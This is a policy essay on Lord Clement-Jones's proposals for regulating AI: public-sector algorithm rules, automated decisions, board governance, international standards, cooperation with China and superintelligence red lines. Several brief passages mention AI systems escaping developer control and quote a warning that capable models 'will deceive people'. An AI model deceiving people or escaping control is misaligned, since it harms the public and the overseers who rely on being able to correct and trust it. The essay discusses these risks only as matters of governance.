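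Independent scrutiny of accuracy was the most likely way to catch the fault. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that regulators across the UK had allowed only limited outside challenge to their methods, not published them in full beforehand, and reviewed few individual results by hand, though it accepted that they had very little time. An outside statistician would probably have asked what happens to an excellent student at a weak school.

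Even then, the public might have heard too late, because the bill gives an authority 30 days to publish its assessment. Ofqual could have finished one in late July and released it after results day. And the assessment would not have stopped ministers from going ahead. According to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*, Taylor said the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept such a system, a mistake that came before anyone had designed the algorithm.

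Baroness Jones, for the government, thought the bill unnecessary. Departments already had to publish details of their algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and keeping this requirement in policy instead of law made it easier to improve. Data protection law provided other safeguards, and people could complain to the data protection regulator.

At that point, the transparency standard had produced only nine entries since 2022, by Clement-Jones's count. Pressure from ministers then helped. Jones (2025) reported 14 new records in a letter of 6 January, and another ten had appeared by early February. But the government merely recommended the standard to the wider public sector, which includes the councils that give benefit claimants fraud scores.

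Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, supported the bill's aims but called it too prescriptive. He objected to requiring a new assessment for every update, because systems often change daily. The bill requires one only when a system's functionality or scope changes, so this objection is overstated. His objection about pilot projects was stronger, since an authority would have to complete a transparency record before buying a system it had hardly tried. Lane-Fox warned that similar rules in Canada had needed a lot of staff time and training. Clement-Jones, who had based his bill on the Canadian directive, called it "perfectly practical".

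The bill had its second reading on 13 December 2024 and its third on 7 February 2025, when the Lords sent it to the Commons. It got no further than a formal first reading there, according to Westminster Brief. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026, as unfinished private members' bills do.

### Looser rules on automated decisions

Parliament has instead loosened the rules on automated decisions. Data protection law had banned significant decisions made solely by software, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. People can still contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene.

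The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". That should stop a council from avoiding the rules by having a clerk click "approve" without reviewing the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. Under similar provisions for the police, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

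However, these particular safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved. They do not cover an official's decision on a flagged benefit claim that the official has carefully checked, or a police officer's decision whether to stop someone after a facial recognition alert. The change therefore does not answer Clement-Jones's argument about scale.

Enforcement also looks weak. The regulator consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026), but in November it was still calling the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics were threatening legal action over thousands of complaints they said the regulator had ignored. If the critics are right, Jones's assurance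 that people can complain is not very reassuring.

### Company boards and the Horizon scandal

In the December 2024 debate, Lord Knight asked why the bill covered only public authorities, when companies also use software to hire, manage and fire people. Clement-Jones answered that a government with reservations about his limited bill would have even more about a broader one. In chapter 7 of the book, he says that board directors need the skills to understand what technology their company uses and how the company manages it.

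Chng quotes several questions that Clement-Jones wants boards to ask. They cover how often the board discusses ethics and technology, who on the board is accountable and how that fits with the work of technical specialists, and how much risk the business will accept. Answering them means giving someone responsibility for putting a principle such as accountability into practice. Chng expects companies that are still setting up AI governance to find the questions hard to answer.

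The retailer whose CV software passed women at 60% of the men's rate should be able to name a director who can switch the software off and a specialist who has to report problems to her, rather than saying that the technology team handles it. The board should discuss the software before buying it and after any serious complaint, and should see the pass rates for men and women each time. It should also replace vague statements about risk, such as "we have a low appetite", with a specific rule. The retailer would already have broken a rule such as "We stop using the tool if women pass at less than 80% of the men's rate, until someone can justify the gap."

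A board could also answer every question clearly and still choose badly. British directors owe their legal duties to the company, so a rejected applicant cannot sue them for accepting too much risk on her behalf. If the software saves money and few applicants find out about the gap, the board has little financial reason to set a strict limit.

The Post Office scandal shows how badly internal questioning can fail. The Post Office's Horizon accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, reported false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, in cases that relied on Horizon data. Clement-Jones told the Lords that the scandal illustrates "how difficult it is to secure proper redress once the computer says no". English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and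 Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided that evidence.

It would be more useful for a board to ask what evidence would show that a system is wrong, and who outside the company can look for it, than to ask who is accountable. The Post Office had a board throughout the Horizon scandal, and asking who was accountable for the software would have produced a name. But the directors would still have depended on managers who insisted that the software was sound. It took a High Court case by 555 claimants to establish in 2019 that bugs could cause false shortfalls.

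Clement-Jones's bill might not have covered Horizon either. It applies only to new systems, exempts software that merely automates well-understood calculations, and protects "service users", who probably didn't include sub-postmasters. Its logging rules are closer to what sub-postmasters needed, but the bill leaves the logs with the public authority and gives people accused by that authority no express right to see them.

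## Common international standards and cooperation with China

Parliament can write rules only for Britain, but developers sell the same AI software in many countries. Clement-Jones does not expect those countries to pass identical laws. According to Airmic, he argues in the book that countries need shared standards for designing AI ethically, assessing its risks, and testing and auditing it, and he asks everyone involved to make different standards work together. A developer could then test a product once and use most of the results in every market.

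Clement-Jones's argument for common standards is partly commercial. In 2022 he wanted Britain to converge with the EU and the Council of Europe so that British developers could trade freely, and he hoped that common standards would bring in the United States too. In his July 2023 speech he said that exporters would have to meet the EU's requirements anyway, and would also need to adopt risk management standards from NIST, the American government's standards agency, to avoid liability in the United States. If he is right, a separate British standard would give exporters a third set of requirements to meet, with little benefit.

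Others had reached the same view before the book came out. At a January 2024 discussion that Clement-Jones attended, an unnamed speaker said that the battle for one global framework was already lost and that the key word was now interoperability (Foundation for Science and Technology, *Global AI Governance and Generative AI Round table*, 2024).

According to Airmic's summary, countries have not agreed how far the law should make such standards mandatory. Interoperability does not settle that question. Suppose a British and an American standard both include a comparison of pass rates for men and women, and each standards body accepts the other's results. Compliance becomes cheaper for companies that already want to comply, but a developer who follows neither standard breaks no rule unless the law makes one mandatory.

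Clement-Jones was more specific in January 2026, when he told the Lords that Britain needs binding legislation and that standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provide "a good basis" for risk management, testing and monitoring (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He would apply them "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves open which companies would have to follow which standards.

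### Principles, a treaty and technical standards

The OECD's AI principles, first agreed in 2019, are the broadest of the existing agreements. They include fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, but are not binding. *Navigating diverse global AI regulation*, a guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that the whole G20 has adopted them, including the United States and China. Principles that suit both governments are too general to specify what a developer should test. The OECD's definition of an AI system may be more useful, because many countries model their own definitions on it.

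The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as covering AI from design to decommissioning and open to countries outside Europe. But it needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the Council's member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty record, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Britain and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

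British ratification might not change much for private companies, because the convention lets each party choose how to deal with them. The EU will use its AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's obligations to companies, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". Clement-Jones asked in June 2026 when Britain would ratify. Baroness Lloyd gave no date but said the convention creates no new human rights obligations and allows regulation sector by sector, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

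ISO/IEC 42001 is a technical standard that specifies requirements for setting up, maintaining and improving an organisation's AI management system, according to RPC's *Part 4*, another law firm's guide. An auditor can certify that a company assesses its risks and follows up problems. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product, so the developer of a biased hiring tool could hold a certificate. Specialists have matched its clauses to NIST's voluntary risk framework in "crosswalks", a topic listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*. A company that follows one can use a crosswalk to see what the other still requires.

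The European standards have more legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them to add detail to the AI Act's general duties. Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it are presumed to have met the corresponding duty. Those who don't follow it must prove compliance another way. This is one answer to how mandatory standards should be, since the law requires a result and the standard is a recognised but optional way to achieve it.

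### One hiring tool in three markets

Suppose the developer of the CV-screening software is British and wants to sell it to employers in Berlin and New York as well as Birmingham. Its tests still show women getting through at 60% of the men's rate. Some of its evidence would transfer much better than the rest:

| Evidence | How far another market could reuse it |
|---|---|
| Description of the model, its training data and its versions | Almost completely, though EU law prescribes the contents |
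| Security tests | Almost completely, if the software is the same version |
| Pass rates for men and women | The method transfers, but the figures need checking on local applicants |
| Pass rates by ethnic group | Poorly, because countries use different categories and some European ones restrict the collection of such data |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Useful for reassuring customers, but not enough to satisfy the law in any of the three cities |

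The figures for men and women need checking because the software marks down career gaps. German parents can take up to three years' leave per child, while many American mothers are legally entitled to only twelve weeks. A tool that looked tolerable in New York could therefore treat women much worse in Berlin. The AI Act requires developers to use data that suits the place where customers will use the system.

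The laws would differ even if every country accepted the same test. In Birmingham, no AI law requires the developer to run the test, although the employer may need the figures to defend a discrimination claim. In Berlin, the developer will have to examine its data for bias, but can check its own compliance. In New York City, an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish a summary. The New York audit could help the developer in Berlin, but the developer's own check would not meet New York's requirement.

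None of the three sets a simple legal limit on the gap between men and women. American enforcement agencies have traditionally treated a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign, and the tool's 60% would be well below that.

Medical device regulators have gone further in accepting each other's evidence. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system serves regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to allow a device onto the market. Clement-Jones wants roughly the same arrangement for AI, but it depends on regulators requiring audits, and no British regulator requires one for hiring software.

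### Who writes the standards, and how long it takes

Critics object that industry dominates standards bodies. The international committee on AI standards gives each of its 60 countries one vote, according to K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI*, so no single company can outvote the rest. But its members are national standards institutions, which need people to draft the standards. A large developer can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which a charity for job applicants usually can't afford. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, put stakeholder diversity and global inclusion on the agenda of an international summit, which is a sensible response but doesn't fund the charity's participation.

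Technical committees are also a poor place to settle questions of value. *Digital standards are key for protecting democracy* (2021), a comment by the think tank Chatham House republished on WiredGov, points out that digital standards often reflect the values of the engineers who write them, and that they have been written in closed meetings with little outside interest. Its example is "New IP", a Chinese proposal to redesign the internet's basic architecture. Chatham House warned elsewhere that the design would make government control easier.

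Part of the answer is for engineers to define how to measure the gap between men and women, and for elected politicians to decide how large a gap the law will allow. This won't always be possible, because choosing what to measure is already a judgment about what matters. Standards bodies have also promised to pay more attention to rights. Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's deputy secretary general, welcomed their Seoul Statement in *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* as reflecting his organisation's view that AI must not encroach on human rights. But such a general promise does not help a committee choose between a limit of 80% and one of 90%.

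The work is slow. The Commission asked for the European standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The lack of standards was an important reason for postponing the AI Act's duties on hiring software to December 2027. Even if the committees meet their new target, developers will have only about a year to apply the standards before those duties begin.

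Business groups defend the pace. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) says the process takes the time needed to collect contributions from a broad range of people. This defence is reasonable, and it shows that the objections conflict. For example, one of the European emergency measures lets a draft skip its final vote if it passes an earlier one, which saves months but gives outsiders one less chance to object.

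### Cooperation with China

Standards for trade can work among friendly countries, but safety rules for the most capable models need China's participation too. In a passage Sinclair quotes, Clement-Jones writes that Britain can assert its values and want to be competitive without "a consistently hostile stance" to cooperating with China on the safety and ethics of new technology. Chng liked that he gave the tensions with China their own chapter.

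Cooperation with China had divided Clement-Jones's political opponents shortly before the book appeared. When Rishi Sunak invited China to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, his predecessor Liz Truss urged him to reconsider and work with allies, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes. China attended and signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States.

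Clement-Jones treats safety and ethics together, but cooperating on safety is much easier than cooperating on ethics. Neither government would benefit if an AI system escaped its developer's control, and they could warn each other about such an incident without agreeing on free speech. A shared ethical standard for facial recognition would require them to agree on when the state may watch its citizens. In an interview with CXOTalk, Clement-Jones said that China has "a very different value system" and warned against blindly adopting its approach. This is compatible with the book if he means that governments should cooperate with China on safety and be cautious about the rest.

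A harder objection concerns China's motives. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reported a perception among Americans that China habitually puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of common interests. Its researcher Bill Drexel suggested that China might support strict safety rules to slow American developers down if it thought it could not keep up. But such rules could still make AI safer if other countries could check whether China was obeying them.

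There is some evidence of genuine concern in China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American research institute, wants international limits on AI and so has a reason to look for such signals. Scientists' warnings are also weaker evidence than government commitments.

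### The US–China talks and the Manchester Compact

In the CXOTalk interview, Clement-Jones said that an international body to regulate AI would be fantastic in an ideal world, but he was not sure it was "realistic in the short term". He hoped instead for enough common ground between Britain, the EU and the United States for businesses to operate in all three.

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have since begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some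 "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). The talks support the book's view that rivals can cooperate on safety, but neither side can easily hold the other to an unwritten promise.

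Britain wants to turn this interest into a wider agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI deal, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

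- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A government institute can draft faster than a committee of 60 countries, but the other countries will then have to accept a text that Britain wrote. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 at least includes both, although it works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks its commitments.

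Clement-Jones would probably welcome the independent checks, but he disagrees with the government about whether Britain should wait to legislate. Ministers want an international agreement before a domestic AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants Britain to legislate now and also press for binding international obligations. Under the government's approach, a reluctant G20 member could delay a British law by refusing to agree. The Compact is also mainly about the most capable models, so it makes little sense to wait for it before regulating hiring software.

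### Red lines and superintelligence

Sinclair found the book "non-apocalyptic". In January 2026, Clement-Jones still called himself optimistic about AI's potential, but he told the Lords that month that he was "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory". In both debates he spoke in, on 8 and 29 January, he backed international "red lines", limits that no developer may cross.

In the first debate he asked for binding legislation before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work. Lord Leong, for the government, replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Clement-Jones interrupted him to ask whether this gave developers of general AI a "free pass". Leong said the government had to be careful about which level to regulate and was still working out what was best.

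The second debate was about an international moratorium on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field. Clement-Jones argued that regulating how people use such a system would fail, because by then "we will have lost the ability to control it at all". Any effective rule would therefore have to apply during its development.

He said that he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and described it as demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. He seems to have conflated it with the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which contains the ban and those two conditions. The Global Call is an appeal to governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. He did not explicitly support a moratorium, although his speech was clearly sympathetic to one.

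Clement-Jones's support for a ban on superintelligence partly extends the book's position. Rules scaled to risk can include a ban when the possible harm is great enough, and the EU's rules already ban some uses. In July 2023, before the book came out, he had also asked ministers whether they needed to regulate before AGI arrived. But the book proposes regulating each use according to its risk, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop developers from building the model at all, whatever its intended use.

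A moratorium would also need the kind of global agreement he had doubted was realistic. In the Lords, he cited as a precedent the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said every country signed it within two years, during the Cold War. It entered into force within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. Governments could offer industry substitutes for most of the banned chemicals, and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Clement-Jones did not suggest what would persuade the United States or China to join a ban on superintelligence.
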